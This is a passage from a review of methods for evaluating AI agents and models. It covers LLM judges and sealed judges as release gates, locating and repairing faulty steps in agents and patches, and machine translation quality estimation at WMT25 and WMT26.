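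The judge is thus good at detecting large regressions but unreliable on the small differences that many releases involve. Even the judge that rated only satisfaction did about as well on the close pairs, ranking 30% of them wrongly. A judge can also misrank the best agents when the difference between them is larger. Opus 4.8 ranked a version of GPT-5.4 with a 74% success rate above a version of Opus 4.6 with an 87% success rate.

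A gate that is wrong 31% of the time can still lead to progress, as Mishler argues. Suppose each new version is equally likely to be 3 points better or 3 points worse than the current one. A perfect gate would gain 1.5 points per candidate on average. A gate that is right 69% of the time would gain 0.57, or 38% as much, because it would reject some improvements and release some regressions.

In a few of the cases where the judge was wrong about which agent did better in this test, it may still have picked the one that would do better on new tasks. The standard error of a typical agent's reward was about 4 points, so if two agents' measured rewards are 5 points apart, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that the agent with the lower reward is really the better one (treating their results as independent).

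Averaging the scores of four judges also gave 27 errors in 87 pairs. Bodhwani and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the judges getting the same pairs wrong, but the overlap in their data seems only partial. They compared five signals (three judges, the satisfaction judge and a pooled score). Of the 60 close pairs that at least one signal misordered, 22 were misordered by only one signal and 4 by all five. On average, two signals shared 40% of the pairs that either got wrong, about twice what independent errors would produce. That much overlap would limit the benefit of averaging, but it doesn't fully explain why there was none.

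The judge made fewer errors when the researchers left a pair unranked if the gap between its scores was within the range expected from chance. The error rate fell to 14.8% of the pairs the judge still ranked, but it ranked only 31 to 49% of the close pairs, depending on the threshold. The 14.8% appears to represent 4 errors in 27 pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be from 4 to 34%. Unlike the abstention methods in the previous section, this rule does not guarantee a limit on the error rate. The developer still needs another way to decide the unranked pairs, such as checking the database directly on more tasks.

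### Why a free signal misses most failures

The judge costs about $0.60 per decision, so Bodhwani and colleagues also tried a free signal based on whether the conversation ended normally. They first tested it on 12 configurations of one agent, four of which they had deliberately broken, mainly by limiting its message length or the number of steps it could take. The free signal had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward, compared with 0.80 for the judge.

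That test suited the free signal because the broken agents stopped halfway through their tasks. Of the 1,485 failures by the 25 ordinary agents, only 3.5% were conversations cut short. In the rest, the agent finished normally but did the wrong thing, as in the T-shirt example. For these agents, the free signal's correlation with the reward fell to 0.51, while the judge's was 0.94. A developer can reasonably run the free signal after every change to catch a badly set limit, but passing it is almost no evidence that the agent does its job.

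### Keeping the training critic out of the release decision

When a developer trains a series of versions, each release decision also affects the next round, because the version that stays in use collects the new training data. *Keep or Roll Back?* (Huang, Wan et al., 2026) studied this with driving policies, which plan a car's path from camera images. In each round, the policy proposed 20 paths for each of 20,000 images from Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore. A critic, a neural network that predicts a driving score, picked one path per image, and the policy trained on those choices.

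In some runs, the critic also decided whether to keep the new version, using other images from the same cities. In the rest, a sealed judge decided, using the actual driving score on 16,685 images from Boston. This score runs from 0 to 1 and covers collisions, staying on the road and progress. The training process had no access to the judge or its images.

The sealed judge compared the old and new versions on one recorded drive after another and kept updating an interval for the average difference. It accepted the new version as soon as the whole interval was above zero and rejected it as soon as the whole interval was below zero. If neither happened by the end, the old version stayed. If the drives are independent draws, the chance of accepting a version that isn't better is at most 5%, even though the test can stop at any time.

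The sealed judge accepted none of the 45 candidates in the nine main runs. It rejected 38 and left 7 undecided. The critic decided which candidates to keep in six of the runs. It kept three, all of which were worse in Boston than the versions they replaced, by about 0.02 on average.

A gate that rejected everything would also have accepted none of the 45, so Huang and colleagues tested the sealed judge on real improvements. Among 76 pairs of policies whose true difference they knew, it accepted 11 of 12 gains and none of 59 losses. They also trained the policy to imitate expert drivers, a method that was likely to improve it. The sealed judge accepted all 11 candidates that were a first improvement on the starting policy, while the critic accepted only one. The policy's score rose from 0.638 to 0.674 with the sealed judge as the gate and to 0.649 with the critic.

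The critic is poorly suited to deciding which version to release, partly because training favours whatever it overrates. If it overrates a certain kind of path, it picks that path as a training target and then overrates the resulting policy for the same reason. In the runs where the critic learned from its own choices, it overstated the first new version's gain on the training cities by 0.070. In later rounds its estimates became too low, so its errors can also cause a better version to be rejected.

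Replacing the critic with a perfectly accurate judge would not have been enough. In three further runs from a stronger starting policy, the candidates improved by about 0.05 on the loop's own evaluation images but lost 0.075 to 0.107 in Boston. A test using the true scores on the loop's images would have kept 8 of these 15 candidates. Most of the drop (70%) already appeared on unfamiliar drives in the training cities, so the change of city was not the main cause. A release gate therefore needs test cases from outside the training loop as well as a separate evaluator.

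The separation mattered less in simulated robot tasks, where the test conditions resembled those in training. A classifier that had helped to train the robot policy kept 13 candidates, only one of which was clearly worse, and rejected three that were clearly better. The final policies' success rate rose about as much with this classifier (by 0.21) as with a sealed judge (by 0.18). But in one round the classifier accepted 65 of 196 failures, including some in which the gripper was still holding the object at the edge of the basket.

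A strict gate also blocks small improvements. When the driving policy learned from experts, the sealed judge left all 21 later candidates undecided, although most were slightly better than the versions they would have replaced. Accepting candidates on their true scores in the training cities led to a higher final score in Boston (0.689), because in this case the improvements also held there.

Even a reliable comparison doesn't show that the better version is good enough to release. Huang and colleagues tested two published versions of another driving policy on a real van. The newer one got further around a left-hand bend in all six paired drives, but a safety driver had to intervene before the end of the route in all 12 drives.

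### Rules for blocking, reviewing and recording

A release process can give evaluators different amounts of authority. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that an IT consultancy uses for assistants that answer questions from a client's documents. Each check has one of three modes. A failure in *observe* mode only goes into the report, a failure in *review* mode sends the version to a person, and a failure in *block* mode stops the release. Some failures, such as leaking personal data, always block the release, and missing results never count as a pass.

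The consultants let a judge block a release only if it agrees well enough with human labels on examples from the client's field, preferably at least 100. They repeat the comparison whenever the judge model changes. Zeloni and colleagues show why this is necessary in a test of two judges that looked for answers unsupported by the documents. GPT-4.1 nano always returned correctly formatted verdicts with plausible explanations, but its AUC was only 0.603. GPT-4o had an AUC of 0.783 overall, but only 0.62 on legal contracts.

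To compare two versions, the system estimates the probability that the new version's pass rate is more than 3 points lower than the old one's. In its stricter setting, it sends the new version to review if that probability is at least 40% and blocks the release if it is at least 80%. In simulations with 200 test cases, this rule released 22.2% of versions that were 5 points worse. A simple rule that released any version scoring no more than 3 points below the old one released 29.3% of them. But the stricter rule also held back 23.8% of versions that were no worse, compared with 17.9% for the simple rule. Neither rule can reliably detect a 5-point drop with only 200 cases.

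The system also lets a single case override the average. This is appropriate for a leak of personal data, but it means that one failed check in review mode sends the whole version to a person, even if the failure is a false alarm. If a judge wrongly fails 10% of good answers and its errors are independent, the chance that 100 good answers all pass is about 1 in 38,000. With that judge in review mode, practically every version would need human review, however good it was.

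## Finding and repairing the faulty step in agents and code

A release test can show that a new version of an agent fails more often than the old one, but to fix the agent, a developer needs to know where it goes wrong. An overall score rarely helps with this. *LEXARA-RF* (Palani and Setlur, 2026) gives the example of an agent that draws charts. A user asked for the top ten customers by profit in 2023, and the agent plotted sales instead. The chart still scored 89 out of 100 because the score averages eight metrics, five of which were perfect.

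The separate metrics are more useful. The one for choosing the right columns of data was 50. Developers can also run many tests and record which components each one used, or step through a single failed run. Some evaluators of machine translation mark the faulty words. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 259 works, adds that feedback allows a targeted repair only if it locates the failure at a scale the system can edit. For example, an agent that can only redraw a whole picture gains little from learning which object is in the wrong place.

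### Four measures of repair

Four measures describe how well a repair system works. Detection is the share of failures that the evaluator notices, or 1 − *f* in the earlier notation. Localisation is how often it names the faulty component or step. The repair rate is the share of bad outputs that become good, and new damage is the share of good outputs that become bad.

Papers often merge these measures. If accuracy rises by two points after a round of repairs, the system may have fixed two outputs in a hundred and broken none, or fixed ten and broken eight. Many experiments also start from outputs the researchers already know are wrong, so detection is perfect by design and the system has no correct outputs to break.

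### Counting which components fail

Software engineers often locate bugs by running many tests and noting which parts of the program each test used. A part that is active mostly in failed runs is a suspect. The Ochiai formula turns this into a score:

score = *n*_f / √(*N*_f × (*n*_f + *n*_p))

Here *N*_f is the number of failed runs, and *n*_f and *n*_p are the numbers of failed and successful runs in which the component was active. The score is the geometric mean of the share of failures that involved the component and the share of the component's runs that failed. Suppose an agent fails 10 runs. Its date parser was active in 8 of those and in 2 successful runs, so both shares are 80% and it scores 8/√(10 × 10) = 0.80. Its search tool was active in all 10 failures but also in 30 successes, so its shares are 100% and 25% and it scores 10/√(10 × 40) = 0.50.

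The formula needs an evaluator to decide which runs failed. If there were 100 runs in total, errors in those verdicts would change the scores as follows:

| Evaluator | Date parser | Search tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No errors | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Random errors (*t* = 0.9, *f* = 0.1) | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Rejects half of the search tool's 30 successes | 0.51 | 0.79 |

Random errors narrow the gap, but the parser still ranks first on average. In the last row, the evaluator penalizes some feature of the search tool's good results (I assume none of those runs used the parser), so the developer would start by repairing a tool that works.

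*SKILLSMITH* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the Ochiai formula to agents that rely on a library of skills (written instructions) and tools (programs). *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) had already applied this kind of analysis to teams of agents. In SkillSmith, a high score is only grounds for suspicion, so the system checks the highest-scoring candidates with unit tests and records of tool calls. If all the scores are similar, a language model reads the complete runs instead.

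Finding the right location matters because a fault in a tool can look like a fault in every skill that uses it. In one of the paper's examples, a program that reads tables picks the wrong column when a header spans several columns. If the system can edit only skills, it has to add a workaround for the same bug to three of them.

A pass-or-fail score can also show no improvement after a correct repair if another fault remains. In an invented task from the paper, an agent has to report a change in debt in millions of dollars. It reads the wrong column and forgets to convert from billions, so it answers −54 instead of +187,000. Correcting only the column would give 187, which would still fail.

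SkillSmith reached 96.1% on questions about US Treasury documents with the largest model, compared with 85.9% for a method that edits only skills. But Wei and colleagues don't report how often the ranking found the faulty component, and they didn't test the system without the ranking. The gain could come entirely from the system's other parts.

### Separate criteria for charts

Palani and Setlur's system has 13 metrics, each scored from 0 to 100, and needs no reference chart. For example, Filter Accuracy is the percentage of requested filters that the chart applies, minus 25 points for each missing filter and 15 for each unrequested one. A chart that applies one of two requested filters and no others scores 50 − 25 = 25.

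Concrete faults mostly lowered the matching metric. When an agent dropped a year filter the user had set earlier in the conversation, Filter Accuracy fell sharply while the other metrics stayed near their usual values. Ambiguous faults affected more metrics. When an agent didn't disclose an assumption about adjusting figures for population, the metrics for disclosing assumptions, offering insight and writing coherently all fell.

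To locate a fault, the researchers looked for the metric that had dropped furthest relative to its usual range. This matched the human diagnosis in at least 90% of 54 responses with concrete faults. If it matched in 49 of the 54, the true rate could plausibly be from 80 to 96%. Each of the six kinds of fault had only 5 to 11 examples.

Choosing what to repair by the lowest score could lead to the wrong fix. In the profit example, the lowest score was 25, for disclosing assumptions, because the agent never mentioned that it had substituted sales for profit. An agent told to fix that might add a note about the substitution but leave the chart showing sales. Palani and Setlur didn't test whether their metrics lead to successful repairs.

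### The first wrong step in a run

A long run can contain hundreds of steps, and a mistake in one may become visible only much later. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) distinguishes two measures of how well a method locates the mistake. Step accuracy is how often the method names the exact step that caused the failure. Agent accuracy is how often it names the right agent in a team, which is easier because each agent may act many times. The best configuration of *FALAT* (2026) named the right agent in 73.0% of one set of failed runs but the right step in only 29.1%. Even allowing an error of five steps, step accuracy reached only 53.4%. The labels used to calculate such figures are also uncertain because finding the decisive step can require expert knowledge, as *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out.

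*Doctor-RAG* (Jiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) locates and repairs errors made by agents that search for documents and then answer a question. A small model classifies the error in a failed run as one of four types and finds the earliest faulty step. The system keeps everything before that step and applies the repair for that type of error.

| Error | What happened | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
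| Format | The answer is right but worded differently from the key | Rewrite the answer |
| Reasoning | The agent found the right documents but misused them | Reason again from the faulty step, with the same documents |
| Retriever | A sensible query returned too little | Reword the query and fetch more documents |
| Search | The query itself rested on a mistake | Plan and search again from that point |

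An agent had to determine whether Pulandian District or Kaiyuan is further south in China. It found documents placing Pulandian in the south of Liaoning province and Kaiyuan in the northeast, but answered Kaiyuan. Doctor-RAG classed this as a reasoning error and corrected the answer without another search.

The table shows the share of failed runs that each method repaired for three types of agent, averaged over three sets of questions. All the agents used Qwen3-8B. RAG-Critic is an earlier method that diagnoses the failure but doesn't locate the exact step.

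| Agent | Run again from the start | RAG-Critic | Doctor-RAG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReAct | 12.2% | 13.9% | 21.8% |
| Search-o1 | 9.8% | 9.9% | 22.5% |
| Search-R1 | 16.6% | 12.2% | 19.8% |

Doctor-RAG was also 1.7 to 4 times as fast as running the agent again, counting the time spent on diagnosis but not on training the diagnostic model. It still left about four fifths of the failures unrepaired.

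These repair rates depend on information that a working system wouldn't have. The diagnostic model is given the correct answer, so detection is perfect and localisation is easier. For format errors, the system writes at least ten versions of the answer, and the repair counts as successful if any of them matches the key. Format errors made up 12% of the failures but about a quarter of the successful repairs, calculated from the published rates. Many of these were arguably false rejects by the evaluator rather than failures of the agent, such as an answer of "27 years old" marked wrong because the key has "27".

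It is less clear how much the diagnosis itself contributes. The small model chose the same error type as a much stronger model, Qwen3.5-Plus, in 81.3% of cases, but this doesn't measure whether it found the right step. Repairs succeeded 22.1% of the time when the two models agreed on the type and 10.5% when they disagreed, but the cases where they disagreed may have been harder. When Jiao and colleagues repaired those 587 cases again using the stronger model's labels, the success rate rose only from 17.2% to 19.8%. The paper doesn't explain why the rate with the original labels is 10.5% in one analysis and 17.2% in the other, a bigger difference than the improvement. Most of the disagreements were between retriever and search errors, which have similar repairs.

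The more direct test was to remove parts of the system. On MuSiQue, the question set with the smallest gains, repair raised accuracy by 11.4 points. The gain fell to 8.6 points when repair always started from the beginning of the run, and to 6.3 when every error received the same generic repair. Knowing the type of error therefore helped more than knowing the step where it occurred, at least on these questions.

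### Planting faults at known steps

Agreement with a stronger model doesn't prove that a diagnosis is right. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) created failures whose origin they knew. They took questions an agent had answered correctly, stopped the run after a chosen search, tampered with its results, and let the agent continue. In one experiment, they removed the documents, replaced them with irrelevant ones, or added false or outdated claims. In another, they changed a single fact in relevant documents.

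The agents often recovered, because a later search could find the right information. With tampered documents, they still answered correctly 82 to 84% of the time. With a changed fact, they recovered 71% of the time after the first search, 70% after the second and 27% after the third. Pothuru and colleagues left recovered runs out of the localisation scores, since these had no wrong answer to explain. Counting them as missed diagnoses would have penalised a diagnoser for the agent's recovery. However, the remaining runs at each depth come from largely different questions, so depth may not be the cause of differences between depths.

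The researchers compared four ways of finding the faulty search, all of which used the correct answer. A coverage rule names the first search whose documents contain too few words from that answer. A judge reads the whole run. The other two methods, frozen repair and regeneration, replace one search's results at a time with clean ones and name the first search where this restores the correct answer. Frozen repair leaves the other searches unchanged, while regeneration lets the agent redo everything after the replaced results.

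| Method | Tampered documents: search 1 / 2 / 3 | Changed fact: search 1 / 2 / 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage rule | 91% / 0% / 0% | 100% / 0% / 0% |
| Judge | 26% / 25% / 43% | 43% / 49% / 57% |
| Frozen repair | 51% / 25% / 48% | 88% / 59% / untested |
| Regeneration | not used | 92% / 14% / untested |

The last two methods have no result for a changed fact in the third search because the researchers allowed them only two attempts, starting with the earliest search. The researchers call the coverage rule "Doctor-RAG", but it is a simple adaptation, so its zeros don't measure the performance of the model that Jiao and colleagues trained.

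The coverage rule's 91% and 100% are not evidence of diagnostic skill either. Early searches in a chain rarely return the final answer, so the rule almost always selects the first search. With tampered documents, always selecting the first search would have been right in 43 of the 100 failures, compared with 41 for frozen repair, 39 for the coverage rule and 29 for the judge. That comparison favours always selecting the first search because the first search had the most failures. If all three depths count equally, frozen repair averages 41%, always selecting the first search 33% and the judge 31%.

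The methods that favour early searches failed on deeper faults, but the judge's accuracy didn't fall with depth. For tampered documents, its 43% accuracy on the third search may partly reflect a tendency to name late searches, since it also named a late search for a third of the faults planted in the first. On changed facts in the second search, the difference between the judge (49%) and frozen repair (59%) could be due to chance. The researchers didn't measure how often an agent fails when it just repeats the later steps, so some failures may have nothing to do with the planted fault.

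Planted false facts usually did not appear in the agent's later queries or wrong answers. Of the 177 wrong answers that followed a changed fact, only 60 repeated any of the false information. In the 301 cases where the agent searched again, the false information appeared in a later query only 19 times.

The methods disagreed about which step was faulty in one run. The agent had to name the president of the country that had set up a truth commission with Satyo Husodo's country of birth, which meant finding Indonesia, then East Timor, then Francisco Guterres. The researchers replaced "East Timor" with "Chris Harrison" in the results of the second search, and the agent eventually reported that the documents didn't name the president. Frozen repair correctly identified the second search as the faulty step, but the judge picked the third, and the coverage rule and regeneration picked the first.

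Regeneration tends to place the fault at too early a search, because rerunning from the first search also replaces the tampered results of the second. It therefore locates faults poorly, but the agent still gets the right answer. A repair system like Doctor-RAG can tolerate early guesses better than late ones, because starting too early mainly wastes work, while starting too late keeps the fault in the part that the system reuses. Always choosing the first search would diagnose nothing, and the repair would amount to running the agent again.

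### Which lines of a patch matter

Programs have a similar problem, because a patch may change many lines and a failed test doesn't show which of them was wrong. In *BOOSTAPR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to fix bugs by giving more of the reward or penalty to the lines that seemed to matter most. A second model needed labelled examples of faulty edits to learn which lines those were.

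The researchers based 62% of the labels on failed patches directly on the error trace, a list of the function calls that led to the failure, and blamed an edited line on that path. For another 27%, the trace didn't identify a particular failed check, so they made a rougher guess based on which edited functions appeared in it. Most of the remaining labels came from patches that couldn't run at all, where every line received the same label. People agreed with 41 of 50 labels taken directly from traces and 32 of 50 guessed ones. With samples this small, the difference is only borderline evidence that the direct labels are better.

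Assigning credit to lines raised the share of bugs fixed on SWE-bench Verified from 38.3% to 40.7%. The gain was 3.6 points for bugs that resembled training examples with direct labels and 1.1 points for the others, although the two groups may differ in other ways. Labels that are wrong a fifth or a third of the time can still be useful in training, but a system that used them to decide which line of a single patch to rewrite could rewrite the wrong line every time a label was wrong.

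### New damage

The set of bugs the model could fix changed more than the 2.4-point improvement suggests. In one of three training runs, the model trained with line-level credit fixed 30 bugs that the version without it had not, but failed on 18 that the other version had fixed, more than 9% of that version's successes. Some of these differences would probably occur between any two training runs, so line-level credit may not have caused all 18 losses. Li and colleagues report *p* = 0.049 for this comparison, but a standard two-sided exact test on 30 gains and 18 losses gives about 0.11. The similar results in all three runs are better evidence that the overall gain is real.

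SkillSmith measures damage more directly, as the share of tasks on which the updated system does worse. That share was 2.1% for the full system. It rose to 8.9% when the model could edit tools without having to update the skills that depend on them, and to 7.6% when the system kept no record of failed edits. Wang and colleagues likewise recommend rechecking everything that depends on a changed part, because a repair can make earlier test results out of date.

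Such checks need enough test cases. SkillSmith had only eight validation questions for one benchmark. An edit that breaks one task in twenty would break none of those eight about 66% of the time.

How much damage is acceptable depends on the share of flagged outputs that are bad. In the first section's example, the evaluator flagged 180 bad chatbot replies and 980 good ones. If automatic repair fixed a fifth of the bad replies, roughly Doctor-RAG's success rate, it would correct 36. Spoiling 3.7% of the flagged good replies would cancel that gain. If 20% of all replies were bad instead of 2%, the same evaluator would flag 1,800 bad replies and 800 good ones, and repair would fix more replies than it spoiled as long as it spoiled less than 45% of the flagged good ones.

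## Machine translation: one evaluation for review, release and correction

Translation companies face the same choice between review, release and repair, often for every sentence of a text. A company that translates its help pages by machine, for example, has to decide which sentences a human editor should see, which can go online unedited and which words need correcting. Quality estimation supports all three decisions by judging a translation against the source text alone. Older metrics compare it with a reference, a human translation of the same text, which a company usually doesn't have when it translates a text for the first time.

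The main public test of these methods is a yearly competition at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 16 language pairs, from Czech–German to English–Maasai. Participants could predict a translation's quality score, mark its errors, or correct it.

### How people and metrics mark errors

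Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), an annotator marks each span (stretch of text) that contains an error and gives the error a category and a severity. WMT generally subtracts 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one. The annotation guidelines in *Contrastive ESA* (2026) use the same two severities and define a minor error as an imperfection that leaves the core message intact and a major error as one that confuses or misrepresents the meaning.

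Lavie and colleagues give the example of the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian"), translated as "I don't speak Spanish!" An MQM annotator might mark it like this:

| Span | Category | Severity | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | Mistranslation | Major | −5 |
| Spanish | Mistranslation | Major | −5 |
| ! | Punctuation | Minor | −1 |

The sentence scores −11. For 14 of the 16 language pairs, WMT25 used a simpler scheme called Error Span Annotation (ESA). Annotators mark each error's span and severity but not its category, then set an overall score on a slider from 0 (broken) to 100 (perfect).

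Learned metrics imitate these annotations. COMETKiwi22 reads the source and the translation and predicts a single score. XCOMET predicts error spans as well as a score, and a general language model can be prompted to do either. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a system that produces one list of errors and takes both the spans and the score from it. A text counts as error-free if the list is empty.

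### Ranking systems and ranking single translations

WMT25 checked the predicted scores against human scores in two ways. The system-level measure is higher when the evaluator's scores lead to the same statistical conclusions as human scores about which translation system is better. The segment-level measure compares pairs of translations of the same text and gives the share that the evaluator's scores put in the same order as human scores. A predicted tie counts as correct only if the human scores also tie. A segment here is often a whole paragraph. The table gives averages over the 14 language pairs with reference translations.

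| Evaluator | Uses a reference | System level | Segment level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1, simple prompt | No | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref, a prompted reasoning model | Yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4, simple prompt | No | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA-v2, a prompted GPT-4.1 mini | No | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1, similarity of meaning | Yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF, overlap of short strings of letters | Yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
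| Sentinel-cand, sees only the translation | No | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| COMETKiwi22 | No | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Sentinel-src, sees only the source | No | 0.509 | 0.193 |

GPT-4.1 was among the best at ranking translation systems, but on single segments it did slightly worse than Sentinel-cand, a control that is not given the source text. A metric that ranks systems well can therefore be unreliable on single segments.

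The other control, Sentinel-src, gives every translation of a text the same score, so its 0.193 in the last column must be the share of pairs that people tied. Guessing an order for every pair would then be right about 40% of the time. The best evaluator, at 56%, is not far above that, although some of the shortfall comes from noise in the human scores. On the two language pairs without references, the best segment-level result was 0.528, compared with 0.492 for Sentinel-cand.

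Coarse scores may explain part of the gap between the two columns. A judge that gives several translations 85 out of 100 leaves them tied, which counts against it whenever people had a preference. These scores can still rank the systems correctly when averaged over many segments. Lavie and colleagues don't settle on an explanation, and they were surprised that metrics as simple as chrF led the segment-level ranking.

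Those simple metrics also systematically penalise good translations that differ from a poor reference. Their system-level agreement with people was 0.14 to 0.16 lower on the language pairs with the worst references than on those with the best.

A statistically significant difference in the evaluator's scores isn't enough for a company to choose between two translation systems. With GPT-4.1 as the evaluator, a gap of 1.5 points between two systems had an 80% chance of being significant by the evaluator's own scores. The gap had to reach 6.1 points for an 80% chance that human scores would also differ significantly.

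### Metrics that helped to train the system

Some developers had tuned their translation systems to score well on automatic metrics, for example by using a metric as part of the reward. Lavie and colleagues therefore repeated the system-level comparison on only the systems unlikely to have been tuned this way, mostly general language models and public translation services.

| Evaluator | All systems | Systems probably not tuned on metrics |
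| --- | --- | --- |
| COMET22, a learned metric that uses a reference | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| Sentinel-cand | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |

The learned metrics matched human judgments more closely after the tuned systems were removed, while agreement hardly changed for GPT-4.1 and chrF. This would be expected if a metric overrates the systems trained on it, as the critic did with the driving policies. The comparison isn't controlled, though, because the two groups of systems differ in other ways. Sentinel-cand's large improvement suggests that tuning may partly produce text that reads well on its own, whether or not it matches the source. Lavie and colleagues advise developers not to compare versions of a system with any metric used in its training.

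### Choosing which sentences an editor sees

The segment-level measure is also limited for triage because it compares only translations of the same text. A company has one translation of each text and must decide which texts need an editor, so the scores must be comparable across texts, as with the programs filtered for training.

WMT25's test on catastrophic translations comes closer. The organisers counted a translation as catastrophic if a human annotator gave it less than 10 out of 100, and tested how well each evaluator found them. The table gives F1 scores in per cent. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the share of catastrophic translations that the evaluator flags.

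| Evaluator | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian | Estonian | Icelandic | Russian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second human annotator | 98 | 78 | 86 | 24 | 46 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 39 | 74 | 23 | 54 | 15 |
| Claude 4 | 77 | 61 | 73 | 19 | 49 | 16 |
| COMETKiwi22 | 84 | 58 | 55 | 14 | 41 | 13 |
| Sentinel-src | 76 | 18 | 8 | 14 | 26 | 13 |

The Arabic results are poor despite the high scores. Nineteen evaluators scored exactly 76%, including Sentinel-src, which never sees the translation. An evaluator would almost certainly get that score by flagging every translation, which implies that about 61% of the translations were catastrophic. Many were in Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian. The second annotator noticed this nearly every time, but Claude 4 scored barely higher than it would have by flagging everything.

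The evaluators were much more useful in Serbian, where a common fault was using the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic. The lowest score in that column of the full results was 7%, so at most about 4% of the translations were catastrophic. If GPT-4.1's precision and recall were both 74%, an editor who read only the flagged translations would read at most 4% of the total and miss about a quarter of the catastrophic ones. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the organisers chose each evaluator's threshold to give the best F1 on the test data.

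In Estonian and Russian, even the second annotator scored poorly. When people disagree this much about which translations are catastrophic, low scores don't necessarily mean the automated evaluators are bad.

WMT25 did not measure how much editing such a selection would save, although quality estimation began with that aim. According to *Estimating post-editing effort* (2019), WMT's early tasks involved predicting how much effort editors thought a translation needed. Later tasks used editing time and HTER, roughly the number of edits per word.

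A prediction of HTER is partly a prediction about the editor. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), a group of language-technology experts had an HTER more than 10 points higher than a group of translators did. The editor's expectations may matter too. *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021) slipped unedited machine output into a batch of edited translations for reviewers to check. The reviewers changed it less than they changed some of the edited translations.

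HTER also leaves out reading time. A correct sentence that an editor reads and leaves unchanged has an HTER of zero, so HTER doesn't record the time a company saves by skipping review of such sentences.

### Publishing without an editor

The next edition of the competition, WMT26 (2026), covers 21 language pairs and replaces the correction task with a release task, in which participants must identify segments that can be published without human work. WMT26 counts a segment as error-free if its human score is at least 85 and the annotator marked no errors.

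The task ranks evaluators by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for labels unrelated to the truth. In terms of the true-accept rate *t* and the false-accept rate *f*,

MCC = (*t* − *f*) × √(*q*(1 − *q*) / (*a*(1 − *a*))),

where *q* is the share of segments that are error-free and *a* is the share that the evaluator accepts. Unlike accuracy, MCC gives no credit to an evaluator that rejects everything, even when error-free segments are rare.

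MCC doesn't always favour the evaluator that a publisher would want, however. Suppose 300 of 1,000 segments are error-free:

| Evaluator | Published unedited | Of those, with errors | MCC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lenient (*t* = 0.8, *f* = 0.2) | 380 | 140 (37%) | 0.57 |
| Strict (*t* = 0.4, *f* = 0.03) | 141 | 21 (15%) | 0.49 |

The lenient evaluator has the higher MCC and spares editors more than twice as many segments, but it also lets nearly seven times as many segments with errors be published. That might be acceptable for chat messages, but even the strict evaluator would let through far too many errors for instructions on using insulin.

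*Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) describes a cheap entry for this task. GPT-5.4 scores up to 20 segments at a time without reasoning and isn't required to name errors. A threshold then turns the scores into labels. Garland and Berger expected the best threshold to shift, because in 2026 the human annotators rated competing translations side by side for the first time. So they looked for prompts whose MCC stayed nearly constant over a range of thresholds, even if another prompt had a higher peak. This is sensible when labels for the new conditions don't exist yet. A company with its own edited translations could set the threshold on those, as in the earlier section on abstention.

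They had no test data for Northern Sámi, which neither of them speaks, so they made some by adding random mistakes to half of 2,000 segments. An evaluator that detects a random word in a sentence may still miss the fluent mistranslations that real systems produce. The WMT26 findings appeared at the conference in October, and the programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page lists their subtitle as "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators".

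A publisher also needs to know about an evaluator's blind spots, which an average such as MCC can hide. Researchers contributed test sets to WMT25 to expose them. CoDrift contains translations that start faithfully and then drift into fluent but irrelevant text, and popular metrics often scored them highly. GAMBIT+ pairs translations that differ only in the grammatical gender of an occupation, where the source text doesn't specify the person's gender. Every evaluator in the analysis scored the two versions differently, with average gaps from under 4% to over 100% on a normalised scale. Most favoured the masculine version overall, though often not for jobs such as nursing.

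### Marking the wrong words

In WMT25's span task, participants had to mark the same characters as the human annotators. A correct span with the wrong severity earned half credit. The table gives percentages averaged over language pairs. Micro-F1 pools all the characters for a language pair, while macro-F1 gives each segment equal weight.

| Marked by | Precision | Recall | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
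| GemSpanEval, a fine-tuned Gemma 3 | 27.7 | 10.9 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| XCOMET-XXL, the stronger baseline | 21.0 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 16.1 |
| AIP, prompted OpenAI reasoning models | 9.8 | 20.2 | 11.6 | 30.3 |
| AutoLQA, a fine-tuned GPT-4o mini | 15.6 | 9.7 | 9.1 | 15.9 |
| Second human annotator (14 pairs) | 47.0 | 48.3 | 47.5 | 71.6 |

GemSpanEval won on micro-F1, the official measure, by less than a point over the baseline, but AIP would have won easily on macro-F1. All the systems scored far below the second annotator on average, though much of that gap comes from languages where annotators marked whole segments as wrong. The second annotator reached 93% on English–Maasai and only 12% on English–Japanese, where AIP reached 10%.

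The results give little evidence that good scorers also mark errors well. OpenAI's o3 powers both TASER, which was among the best at ranking systems, and AIP, which had the lowest precision in the span task. The two use different prompts, and AIP also uses o4-mini, so the comparison is only rough. GemSpanEval's developers built a separate model, MetricX-25, to predict scores.

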